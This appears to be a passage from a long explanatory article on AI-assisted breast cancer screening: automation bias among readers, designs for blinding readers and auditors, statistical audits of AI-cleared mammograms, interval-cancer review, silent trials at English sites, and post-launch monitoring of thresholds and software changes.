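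The study was not randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed. The team adjusted for some differences, but Zhou points out that it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, and these are the adenomas that matter most. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so tired or hurried doctors might explain the drop. Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months.

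Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three phases. Less experienced doctors did so more often while using AI, but their adjusted results were no better or worse afterwards than before.

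The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. Doctors who are used to AI prompts may search less carefully when the AI is off, then recover once they know it won't come back. If so, a breast screening service should worry less about permanent loss of skill than about days when some readers have AI and others don't, or when the software fails without readers noticing. Neither study shows that this happens with mammograms.

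### Reading the images before seeing the AI's result

An experiment led by Pesapane suggests that having readers make up their own minds before they see the AI's result isn't enough to keep their judgement independent. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls this step the cheapest protection available.

In that experiment, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they read the images first, they still changed a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). This gives little reason to think that reading the images first solves the problem, though an experiment with so few readers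 can't rule out a moderate benefit, and the two percentages measure slightly different things.

Evidence from lung scans is a little more favourable. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review, cites two studies in which sensitivity was about 2 percentage points higher when radiologists saw the AI's result after their own reading instead of during it. Seeing the result afterwards also made the work take longer.

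Reading the images before seeing the AI's result probably does little if the reader can then change the decision without a record. A stricter rule would be to record the reader's first decision and let the AI's result reopen a "no recall", but never cancel a recall unless another person agrees. PRAIM's safety net works this way for high-scoring cases.

Pesapane's team also tried showing heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, and the rate of wrong decisions fell by about half, to 17.8% when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second. Heatmaps may help less in the clinic, because the researchers had created the AI's errors by changing its ratings. If the heatmaps still reflected the original ratings, they could have revealed the errors, which a heatmap wouldn't do when the AI has really overlooked a cancer. The radiologists also saw the heatmaps only in the last of three rounds,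 so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Dratsch proposes showing readers how confident the AI is, but the normal mammogram with scores of 35% and 10% shows how this could backfire. Low scores that reassure readers about a healthy woman could just as easily reassure them about a woman with cancer.

### Giving the AI and the reader separate jobs

Hiding the AI's result from the reader is the surest way to keep the first human judgement independent. GEMINI's additional read hid it from the first two readers, so a low score could not make them less careful. This is the best tested of the countermeasures, because it found 11 extra cancers in a live service. But the study did not compare it with showing readers the AI's marks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from hiding the result.

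Reviewers can still dismiss a correct AI flag, as the London arbitrators did. Warren and colleagues suggest, but did not test, sending the cases about which the AI is most confident straight to further tests, without arbitration. MASAI's readers recalled fewer than half of the women with the very highest scores, despite instructions that favoured recall.

Fewer wrong marks would probably help too. The AI put an average of 1.27 marks in the wrong place on the images of the 93 women whom the London arbitrators wrongly sent home, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Taib's team wants vendors to set thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers without adding marks. These aims conflict, because a lower threshold usually means more marks. More marks also slow reading. Readers took a median of 34 seconds over images with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none.

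### Hiding the AI's result from an auditor

An auditor checking cases that the AI called negative should not see its score or marks. Hiding them may not be enough. If the auditor opens a folder that contains only cases the AI has cleared, they will still know the AI's result and expect to find nothing. It would be better to mix these cases into an ordinary worklist and have the auditor record a decision on each case before learning whether the AI had cleared it.

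No trial described here tested this on real audits. The support for it comes from the experiments with wrong advice and from evidence that the mix of cases changes how people read. Even when both readers are human, the value of blinding is not fully settled. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that European guidance used to recommend hiding the first reader's decision from the second, but that the latest version recommends this only for research.

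If auditors have to see an earlier opinion, it helps to tell them that it came from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists saw the marks of a first reader, which was sometimes a person and sometimes an AI. When the radiologists knew which it was, they corrected an error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI.

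But most of that extra correction involved the AI's false alarms. The second readers caught the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it. They always saw the first reader's marks, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more without seeing those marks.

### Slipping known cancers into the worklist

One proposal for keeping readers alert to rare cancers is to insert known cancers into the worklist so that they see them more often. The evidence that this makes people better at finding cancers is weak. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, as particularly stubborn.

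Inserted cancers are more useful as a test of whether readers catch the AI's misses. For this, a hospital should choose old cases that its own AI scores low but that a careful reader can see, and show them with their real scores. It would need quite a few, because even if readers missed 15 of 50 inserted cancers, their true miss rate could be from about 18 to 45%. Staff would also have to remove the inserted cases from the system before anyone sent letters or counted the results.

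Telling readers their error rates might help them miss fewer cancers. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed fewer rare targets after they were given false but plausible error rates for their own work. A hospital shouldn't lie to its readers, but it could measure their true error rates by inserting cases with known diagnoses. Whether accurate feedback would work as well is unknown.

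### Earlier mammograms and written reasons

Comparing a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones helps readers dismiss false alarms, as it did for GEMINI's panel. It can also mislead them, because a slow-growing cancer may look much the same as it did three years earlier. Of the 93 women with cancer whom the London arbitrators wrongly sent home, about 70 had earlier images, and the arbitrators said these had changed their decision in about 46 cases. Nobody randomised readers to see earlier mammograms, so these figures can't show whether the images did more good than harm. Readers should keep using earlier mammograms, but a lack of visible change is not enough reason on its own to dismiss a suspicious finding that the AI has marked in the right place.

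Pesapane also proposes that readers write one line whenever they disagree with the AI, so that after a year the department can see where the software fails. This is sensible but untested, and it could make automation bias worse, because a busy reader can avoid the extra work by agreeing. Allan Tucker, of Brunel University of London, makes a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's article: a clinician who may have to defend overruling the AI could find it safer to go along with it.

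A service could avoid this by asking readers for a reason only when they dismiss the AI's warning, not when they want to recall a woman the AI scored low. At the rate in the London study, readers would write about 53 notes for every 1,000 women, which would take less than half an hour at 30 seconds each. If one of the women later turned out to have cancer, her note could show whether the AI had marked the wrong place or an old mammogram had reassured the reader.

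## Auditing the cases that were cleared

Human readers never open the cases an AI clears, so they leave no notes on them. To learn how many cancers those cases contain, a service can have someone read a sample, which gives an answer within weeks. It can also wait to see which of the cleared women are later diagnosed with cancer, which takes one to three years.

### Running the audit

The service should decide what counts as a miss before anyone opens an image. For a re-reading, it is sensible to count a cancer as a miss if one of the service's own readers would have recalled it, because the programme missed that cancer only as a result of clearing the case. The net false omission rate counts the same cancers. Follow-up also needs a time limit. Under *Breast screening*, the English guidance on interval cancers, services calculate their rates using only invasive cancers that appear within 36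 months. But they review the images for all cancers, including non-invasive ones, and extend the limit to 40 months because some women get their next invitation late. The American mammography rules in the eCFR cover only one year of follow-up.

A computer should then draw the sample at random from the full list of cleared cases, so that nobody can pick the easy ones. It is best to re-read the sample before the results go out. The eCFR requires American laboratories to do this with a sample of negative cervical smears, which gives a woman whose sampled slide is abnormal a chance of avoiding a false all-clear. English breast screening services aim to send normal results within two weeks, which should be long enough to re-read sampled mammograms first.

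The auditor shouldn't know that the AI cleared a case, so the sampled cases should go in an ordinary worklist. One simple way to do this is to pick 5% of all women before the AI scores their images, and send those images to a reader whatever the score. A reader would have seen the flagged cases anyway, so the only extra work is reading the cleared ones.

The auditor reads each case as they would at screening, with any earlier mammograms available, and records a decision and the position of anything suspicious. The position matters because the woman may later develop a cancer elsewhere in the breast, which would not count as one the auditor had found.

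Most of the auditor's flags will be false alarms. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists had recalled 5,944 of the 85,220 women whom Mirai would have cleared at a threshold of 0.20. Of those recalled, 141 had cancer, or one in 42. At the same recall rate, radiologists would flag about 210 cases in an audit of 3,000. A second reader should judge each flagged case independently, and a third should settle any disagreement. The women they decide to recall then have the usual tests, which show whether the AI missed a cancer. A list of the flags that the readers dismissed is worth keeping and checking against later diagnoses, because the arbitrators in the London study dismissed many correct warnings.

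### What 3,000 readings can show

Suppose an AI clears 60,000 mammograms a year for a screening service, and 30 of them show a cancer that would lead a reader to recall the patient. A real service wouldn't know how many there were. This one re-reads a random 5% of the cleared cases. That takes about 34 hours for 3,000 readings, at the Norwegian average of 41 seconds each. For now, assume that the auditor spots every such cancer in the sample.

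On average, the audit would find 5% of the 30 cancers, or 1.5. Each of the 3,000 sampled cases has a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing one, so the chance that the auditor would find none in a given year is 0.9995 to the power of 3,000, or 22%.

To see how reassuring a result of zero is, let p be the true rate of missed cancers and n the number of readings. The chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

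(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p = 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a particular operation, but only when n is above 30. It also gives the limit of about 1.2% for Kentucky's unread pathology reports, where specialists found no reportable cancer in a sample of 243.

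If an audit of 3,000 readings finds no missed cancers, the upper limit is 1 missed cancer per 1,000 cleared cases, or 60 among the 60,000 cleared. A manager could truthfully report that this year's audit found no missed cancers, even though the AI had cleared 30 patients with cancer and the audit could not rule out as many as 60.

By the same rule, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cancer when the rate is 1 in 2,000, the service needs 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 readings, which would take about 68 hours. If the auditor finds one cancer in 3,000 readings, the best estimate of the yearly total is 20, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 111. Pooling three years of audits would give a more precise estimate, provided that the vendor hadn't changed the software in the meantime. For example, five finds in 9,000 readings would give an estimate of 33 a year, with an interval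 from 11 to 78.

### Reading more of the cases near the threshold

The service can expect to find more missed cancers with the same 3,000 readings if it uses *stratified sampling*. It sorts the cleared cases into groups by AI score and reads a larger share of the groups where it expects more missed cancers. Suppose that 20 of the 30 missed cancers are among the 10,000 cleared cases with scores closest to the threshold. The service could read 20% of those cases and 2% of the other 50,000.

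| | Random audit | Stratified audit |
|---|---|---|
| Readings near the threshold | 500 of 10,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 |
| Readings of lower-scoring cases | 2,500 of 50,000 | 1,000 of 50,000 |
| Cancers found on average | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Chance of finding none | 22% | Under 2% |
| Cancers that each find near the threshold stands for | 20 | 5 |
| Cancers that each lower-scoring find stands for | 20 | 50 |

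The average of 4.2 is 20% of the 20 cancers near the threshold plus 2% of the other 10.

To estimate the total, the service has to weight each cancer found by the inverse of the share of cases sampled. The auditor read one in five cases near the threshold, so a cancer found there counts as 5. A cancer found among the lower-scoring cases, of which the auditor read one in 50, counts as 50. If the auditor finds four cancers near the threshold and none among the lower-scoring cases, the estimate is 20. One lower-scoring cancer would raise it to 70. Over many years the estimates would average 30, but in about four years out of five the lower-scoring sample would contain no cancer and the estimate would usually be too low.

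Because of those large weights, this stratified audit estimates the total no more precisely than the random one, with a standard deviation of about 24 cancers in both. But it catches more cancers and is better at detecting changes. Suppose a software update doubled the misses in both groups. A random audit with the alarm set at five finds would detect the doubling in 18% of years and give a false alarm in 2%. The stratified audit with the alarm set at nine finds would detect it in 46% of years and give a false alarm in 3%. A service that mainly wants to estimate the total should spread its readings more evenly. Reading 12% of the cases near the threshold and 3.6% of the others would lower the standard deviation to 21, though the auditor would find only about 2.8 cancers a year.

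A software fault could give an obvious cancer a score near zero, and an audit confined to borderline cases would never reveal it. If the service used all 3,000 readings near the threshold, the auditor would find six cancers a year on average, but nobody would check the other 50,000 women. Reading 1,000 low-scoring cases gives only limited protection, because by the rule of three, finding no cancers in them is still consistent with up to 150 among the 50,000. It would probably reveal a much larger failure, however.

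Real cancers may also be less concentrated near the threshold than in this example. Of the 141 cancers that radiologists had caught and Mirai would have cleared at 0.20, 66 scored between 0.10 and 0.20, a range that contains a quarter of the cleared cases. Another 30 scored 0.05 or less, so an audit that skipped the lowest-scoring half of cases could not have found about a fifth of the 141. A random 5% audit would find about seven cancers. If three-quarters of the same number of readings went to cases between 0.10 and 0.20, the audit would find about 11, a useful gain but much smaller than the near-tripling in the imaginary service.

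### The auditor misses cancers too

If the auditor spots only 70% of the cancers in the sample, the service needs about 8,600 readings, not 6,000, for a 95% chance of finding one. Finding no cancers in 3,000 readings then rules out only a missed-cancer rate above 1 in 700, or about 86 cancers a year.

Auditors may catch even fewer than 70% of missed cancers. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, note that most American laboratories that check their work by re-reading negative smears report a sensitivity well above 95%, while large blinded studies have found about 80%. They attribute the gap to the re-reading. In earlier research they cite, re-readers caught only 30% of the abnormalities that the first reading had missed, and none when the study counted only more serious changes. If the auditor caught 30% of the missed cancers, the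 imaginary service would need 20,000 readings.

A service that knows its auditor's sensitivity can correct its estimate of missed cancers by dividing the estimate by that sensitivity. Two cancers found in the random audit suggest 40 were missed in total, and if the auditor detects 70% of cancers, the corrected estimate is 57. The auditor's sensitivity is hard to measure, because the negative cases contain no known cancers to test the auditor on.

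Renshaw and colleagues measured how many abnormal smears a quick review misses by doing the quick review before the full screening. At a hospital laboratory in Montreal, one person looked at each of 51,792 smears, typically for 45 to 90 seconds, and then a colleague screened it fully without knowing the first opinion. The researchers could then count how many of the abnormal smears found by the colleague had been missed in the quick review. A breast service could similarly mix cases the AI had flagged into the audit sample and count how many of the cancers in those cases the auditor caught. This would probably overestimate how well the auditor finds cancers the AI missed, since a cancer that the AI scores low may also be harder for a person to see. Past cancers that the AI scored low would make a fairer test.

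### What the 10% rule has found

This kind of audit has been used longest for cervical smears. American laboratories must re-read at least 10% of the cases their staff have called negative. Under the eCFR, the sample must include randomly chosen cases and cases from women at higher risk of cervical cancer, and a supervisor or another suitably experienced person must do the re-reading. Laboratories also use the results to limit how many slides each member of staff may screen. For automated devices, the regulation refers laboratories to the manufacturer's instructions.

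Re-reading a random 10% of negative smears catches few missed abnormalities. *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) compared three checks on 6,135 smears in Brazil. The 10% review found 7 smears that the laboratory had wrongly called negative. Re-reading the negative smears from women with clinical risk factors found 32, and a quick look at every smear before the full screening found 132. The quick look took twice as long as the 10% review, but no longer than the review based on risk factors. According to *Eficiência do pré-escrutínio rápido, revisão aleatória de 10% e critérios clínicos* (2007), a thesis on the same smears, the 10% review found no high-grade changes, the kind most likely to become cancer.

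The 10% review did better as an estimate. The thesis reports that the reviewers caught 54% of the abnormal smears in their sample. Multiplying the 7 they found by ten and dividing by 0.54 gives about 130, almost exactly the number the quick look found.

That match was partly luck. Amaral, Santos and colleagues (2003), in *Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade*, had two pathologists re-read all 2,750 smears reported as negative, with a third settling disagreements, and found that 84 were abnormal. The 10% review covered 261 smears, and its readers caught 6 of the 12 abnormal ones. The same calculation, scaling those 12 up to all 2,750 smears, gives 126, which is 50% more than the actual 84. The sample also left out five of the six high-grade smears. A one-minute look at every smear caught 62 of the 84, including all six high-grade ones.

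*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that when the programme began in 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England gave all negative smears a rapid second look.

In breast screening, a one-minute look at all 60,000 cleared cases would take longer than giving each one a normal reading, which takes 41 seconds on average. A review based on risk factors would be easier to adopt, because the AI has already ranked the cases by risk. But in the Brazilian study, that kind of review found less than a quarter as many missed abnormalities as a quick look at every case.

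### Waiting for later diagnoses

Follow-up covers every woman who was cleared. The screening service matches its list of cleared cases with a cancer registry, normally by name and date of birth or by an identification number, and looks for cancers diagnosed after the screen. It can repeat the match each year as the registry adds new diagnoses.

In a Polish audit of cervical screening, *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) linked about three million smears from 2010 to 2013 with the national cancer registry. After removing records with impossible dates, such as a screen after the woman's death, they found 613 negative smears from women diagnosed with cervical cancer within the next 42 months. They asked the laboratories for the slides, but received and re-read only 431. Some laboratories had already destroyed theirs, as the law allowed, and one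 refused to send any. A service that clears mammograms should therefore keep the images, the AI score and the software version for at least as long as it plans to follow the women.

Follow-up takes three years, so for the last women in de Vries and colleagues' GEMINI study, who had their mammograms in October 2023, it ended only in October 2026. English services look for interval cancers both in registries and at the meetings where hospital teams discuss newly diagnosed patients. Under the guidance, each service should name one person to coordinate the search and a second to check every entry.

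The US mammography rule doesn't require clinics to search a registry for the cancers whose earlier images they must review. Garrett and colleagues report that about half the cancers in American reviews of false negatives are found through additional screening tests, and the rest through symptoms. A single clinic will see few of these cancers, but FDA's *MQSA Alternative Standard 16* lets groups of clinics combine their audits if they meet certain conditions. The American rule for cervical screening goes further, and when a woman has a high-grade change or cancer, the laboratory must re-read all her negative smears that it still has from the previous five years.

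A count of later cancers doesn't show how many a reader would have caught. In Norway, the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations included 625 interval cancers, although two radiologists had read every examination. At that rate, 60,000 cleared women would have about 53 interval cancers within two years even if readers had seen all their images. The imaginary service's 30 missed cancers would be in addition to these, and some would not be found until the next screen. Because the 53 could vary by 14 in either direction by chance alone, the service might suspect a problem from the total, but it would have to look at the old images to learn more.

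The audit should also review the earlier images of women whose cancer is found at the next screen, since a count of interval cancers leaves these cases out. In a Dutch study, *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, two radiologists independently judged whether each of these cancers had been visible at the previous screen and should have led to a recall.

### Deciding whether the cancer was visible

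English reviewers put each interval cancer into one of four classes:

| Class | What the reviewers conclude |
|---|---|
| Satisfactory | The screening images look normal or benign, with no reason to recall |
| Satisfactory with learning points | Signs are visible with hindsight but hard to spot, and not all readers would recall |
| Unsatisfactory | The cancer is obvious, and every reviewer would recall |
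| Unclassifiable | The images from the diagnosis are missing, or the woman had already had further tests on that breast after the last screen |

Other countries use similar classes, often called true negative, minimal signs and false negative. A Norwegian review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, split minimal signs into subtle but significant findings and non-specific ones.

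For an AI that clears cases, the "unsatisfactory" class matters most because any reader would probably have recalled those women. Readers would also have caught some of the cancers with learning points, but nobody can say which.

A reviewer who knows that a woman developed cancer tends to see signs of it, which is called hindsight bias. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers called some of them positive more often than reviewers who saw the images in their routine work.

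The English procedure reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the reviewers know the woman has cancer. At least two reviewers independently judge the screening images before seeing those from the diagnosis. They then check whether anything they marked is where the cancer was. If they disagree, or think the cancer is obvious only with hindsight, the case goes into the "learning points" class.

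Mixing in normal mammograms is a stronger safeguard. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, three radiologists judged interval cancers mixed with 90 normal mammograms. The team couldn't use the standard classes because it had no images from the diagnosis. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes how a Norwegian team avoided that problem by reviewing in two stages. Five radiologists first read the images of 110 women without knowing who had cancer. In 53 cases, none of them saw anything suspicious, and the team classed these as true negatives. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 cases, this time with the images from the diagnosis.

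Including normal cases also shows how strict the reviewers are. Macios and colleagues mixed ordinary negative smears with smears from women who later had cervical cancer, and three experienced pathologists judged each slide. At least two of the three called the smear abnormal in 54.6% of the analysed cancer cases and 23.9% of the ordinary ones. If they were equally strict with both groups, the laboratories had overlooked abnormal cells in about 40% of the cancer patients' smears. The true share could be higher, since some of the ordinary smears may have contained real changes that never became cancer.

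Reviewers in a Spanish study, *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives*, called 27.1% of the cancer patients' earlier smears abnormal and none of the 122 smears from healthy women. The 27.1% is half the uncorrected Polish figure, but much of the difference may come from how the reviewers read the smears.

The share of interval cancers counted as false negatives also depends on the definition. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* puts it at 20% rather than 7%, apparently because it includes cancers with subtle signs. It cites a survey showing that English screening units classify interval cancers in different ways.

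A service can avoid much of the effect of reviewers' strictness by having the same reviewers assess interval cancers from both AI-cleared cases and cases read by people. These should be mixed with some normal mammograms, and reviewers should not be told which is which, so that any strictness applies to every group. The service could then compare the number of "unsatisfactory" cancers per 1,000 women screened among those cleared by the AI and those whose mammograms were read by people. Women cleared by the AI have lower AI scores and should have fewer cancers, so even a similar rate in the two groups would be a bad sign.

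### What re-reading and follow-up can each show

A re-reading shows what a person would have done with the images, and it can still lead to an early diagnosis for a woman in the sample. But it can't find a cancer that the images don't show. Most English interval cancers had left no visible sign, and the Polish pathologists confirmed 24% of the cancer patients' smears as normal. The audit will therefore undercount the cancers among cleared women. This matters less if the aim is to count only the cancers that the service would have found if it hadn't cleared the women.

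If an auditor spots a harmless cancer, the service records a miss, but follow-up might never reveal that cancer. An audit can therefore somewhat overstate how much clearing cases harms patients, while follow-up can understate it if women move away or the registry is incomplete.

The checks are more useful when the service links them. At the Norwegian rate, about two or three of the 3,000 women in the random audit would have an interval cancer within two years, even though the auditor had passed their images as normal. A blinded review of those images would show whether the auditor had overlooked anything visible. With so few cases, the service would need several years to learn much about the auditor's sensitivity.

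A clean 5% audit is not enough to show that clearing is safe, and a service shouldn't stop using human readers because of one. The audit is useful as an early warning. If a fault made the AI clear 300 visible cancers in a year instead of 30, an auditor who spotted 70% of those in the random sample would find about ten, some of them in the first few months. The registry might take years to show the full extent of the same failure.

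## Testing the system locally and responding when it misses a cancer

A service can audit cleared cases only once the AI is clearing them. Before that, it can test the software on its own patients with a *silent run*, also called a silent trial or shadow mode. The AI scores cases as they arrive, but readers don't see the scores and nobody acts on them. Staff later compare the AI's results with the readers' decisions and the women's diagnoses.

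A silent run can reveal problems that a test on old images would miss, such as a new X-ray machine that changes the scores, or a fault like the one that kept thousands of GEMINI's images from reaching the AI. It can't show whether readers will search less carefully once they see the AI's marks.

Hospitals have little guidance on how to test an AI system locally. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 published evaluations and found no formal guidelines. Most of the evaluations reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer compared the AI's output with what clinicians had found in the same patients. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that silent trials should become mandatory.

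### Two silent runs in English breast screening

AuntMinnieEurope reports that the screening unit at Derby and Burton ran a commercial AI silently on 9,547 cases between December 2023 and March 2024. The project had first used more than 23,000 of the unit's past cases to set and test the AI's threshold. Two readers judged each new case as usual, and staff then reviewed the cases that only the AI or only the readers had flagged.

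South Birmingham's service had done much the same in 2022 with Mia, the product GEMINI tested, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). Smith, Bradley and colleagues (2024) report the full results in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen-Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*.

| | Derby and Burton | South Birmingham |
|---|---|---|
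| Screens | 9,547 | 8,779 |
| Cases that only the AI flagged | 1,135 | 604 |
| Cancers found by reviewing those cases | 0 | 2 |
| Cases that only the readers recalled | 139 | 270 |
| Cancers the AI missed | 8 of 91 | 18 of 79 |

Derby's radiologists, led by Shama Puri, judged the AI unreliable and unsafe for clinical use. It flagged 13.6% of women, while the readers recalled 3.2% after discussing doubtful cases. The unit's readers usually flag 5 to 5.5% before that discussion, which is a fairer comparison, but the AI's rate is still more than twice as high. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* suggests that the AI flagged so many women because it did not compare images with earlier mammograms. Neither news report names the product or includes a reply from its maker.

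Missing 8 of 91 cancers is a miss rate of 8.8% (95% confidence interval about 4 to 17%), which is not clearly worse than one human reader's. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that only one of the two readers missed the cancer in 8.5% of cases at a London hospital, an average of about 4% per reader. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that the figure in Norway was 23%, an average of nearly 12% per reader.

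Both Derby readers had flagged seven of the eight cancers, so if the AI had replaced one reader, the other would have caught at least those seven. But if the unit had cleared every case the AI didn't flag, it would have missed all eight.

The product missed these cancers even though it flagged so many healthy women, which counts against it. Moving the threshold could have reduced the misses or the false alarms, but not both. Derby's decision therefore looks reasonable.

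It is less certain that the AI found nothing the readers had missed. At England's usual rate, about 29 of the 9,547 women would develop an interval cancer within three years, and the reviewers may have dismissed AI flags for some of them. The count of these cancers can't be complete before 2027.

One site's experience is a poor guide to another's. Mia missed almost a quarter of the cancers in Birmingham, but a year later GEMINI's reviewers used Mia to find 11 additional cancers at another site.

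A run of this size is also too small to show that clearing is safe. Even if the AI had caught all 91 of Derby's cancers, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 3.3% by the rule of three. A service should therefore measure sensitivity on several hundred of its own past cancers. It can then use the silent run to check whether images still reach the AI and whether the AI flags the expected share.

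### An old threshold on new machines

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, did both kinds of test with a Google system. They first ran it on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, and the first reader flagged 43.7%. These sensitivities look low because the total includes cancers found at the next screen. Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the first reader.

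The team then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. This removed 115,973 ordinary readings but raised arbitration readings by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Kelly and colleagues counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, because earlier research had timed an arbitration reading at 132 seconds and an ordinary one at 25. The extra arbitration therefore took up a fifth of the time saved, and total reader time fell by 32.1% instead of about 40%. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the staff whose time is saved may not be the ones who do the extra arbitration.

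With the AI as second reader, the first reader or the AI flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed. They missed 40 that the two human readers had flagged, or one for every 2,900 women. Of those 40, 35 were higher-risk (invasive or high-grade in situ). The 231 were counted before arbitration, however, and when Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate cases from the same system, the arbitrators dismissed most of the interval cancers that the AI or the first reader had flagged. Arbitration can't recover the 40, because neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged them.

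The study found no consistent disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. But it couldn't show that the AI's sensitivity was within five percentage points of the first reader's for women in the most deprived tenth of areas or for women of mixed ethnicity. The mixed-ethnicity group had only 21 cancers, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing a group properly takes 150 to 200. A single service would need years to collect that many for a small minority. They also left out women who never came back for another screen, so they may have excluded some whom screening already serves badly.

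Among women at their first screen, the AI flagged 7.1% and the first reader flagged 11.8%, with no loss of cancer detection. The AI does not use earlier mammograms, and these women have none, so the reader has no advantage over it.

The silent run took place between November 2023 and February 2024 at 12 London sites belonging to two of the five services, and included 9,266 women. The team had set the thresholds using images from about 2016. It wanted the percentage of women flagged by the AI to be no more than two points higher than the percentage flagged by the first reader, and it checked this after about two weeks.

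| | AI flagged | First reader flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold brought the first service to the limit of the target but left the second service more than five points above the first reader. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to newer X-ray machines, readers who had become more selective, and a different mix of women. There was a warning in the old data, where the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on one newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one, but only 4,692 of the mammograms came from the newer model.

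Yossi Matias and Shravya Shetty of Google concede in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* (2026) that the AI isn't "plug-and-play" and needs continuous calibration at each hospital. The run included only 73 cancers, too few to show how many more the AI would miss at the new thresholds. A service that adjusts a threshold until the recall rate looks right should also rerun the AI on its past cancer cases at the new setting, preferably cases imaged on its current machines.

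### What to watch after launch

Once the AI is clearing cases, four figures are worth checking every week: the share of cases cleared, the distribution of scores, the share of cases the AI couldn't read, and how often readers disagree with it on the cases they still see. Each figure should be broken down by X-ray machine and software version, because a problem on one machine may not show up in the overall average.

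A rise in the share of women the AI clears is more dangerous than a fall, because a rise leaves more women without a human reading, while a fall only adds to readers' work. Fewer disagreements between readers and the AI may also be a bad sign, since readers may have started to defer to it.

Suppose a service screens 1,650 women a week and clears 70% of them. Chance would move the weekly share by about two points in either direction, so a real rise of one point, or 16 more women a week, wouldn't stand out. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up each week's difference from the expected number. After 12 weeks, the excess would be about 200 women, while chance would rarely produce more than 130.

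*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used such charts to check whether chest X-ray software had begun to report too many or too few findings. The system kept its raw data for only 30 days, which is far too short to trace interval cancers. At one of the two hospitals, the researchers collected the data too late to reanalyse them.

Some changes should prompt a retest before they show up in the weekly figures. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems. The systems covered seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. The audit cites a case in which an image-processing upgrade, hardly visible to the eye, made an AI recall about four times as many women. Whoever maintains the X-ray machines therefore needs to warn the screening service before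 changing the software.

A new version of the AI also needs a retest, even if the vendor calls it an improvement. The service can run the old and new versions on the same women's images and have a reader check every case that the old version flagged and the new one would clear. People should read every case from a new X-ray machine while the AI scores them without showing the results. The same applies when the population changes, for example when a programme starts inviting younger women.

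### Why the weekly figures can look normal

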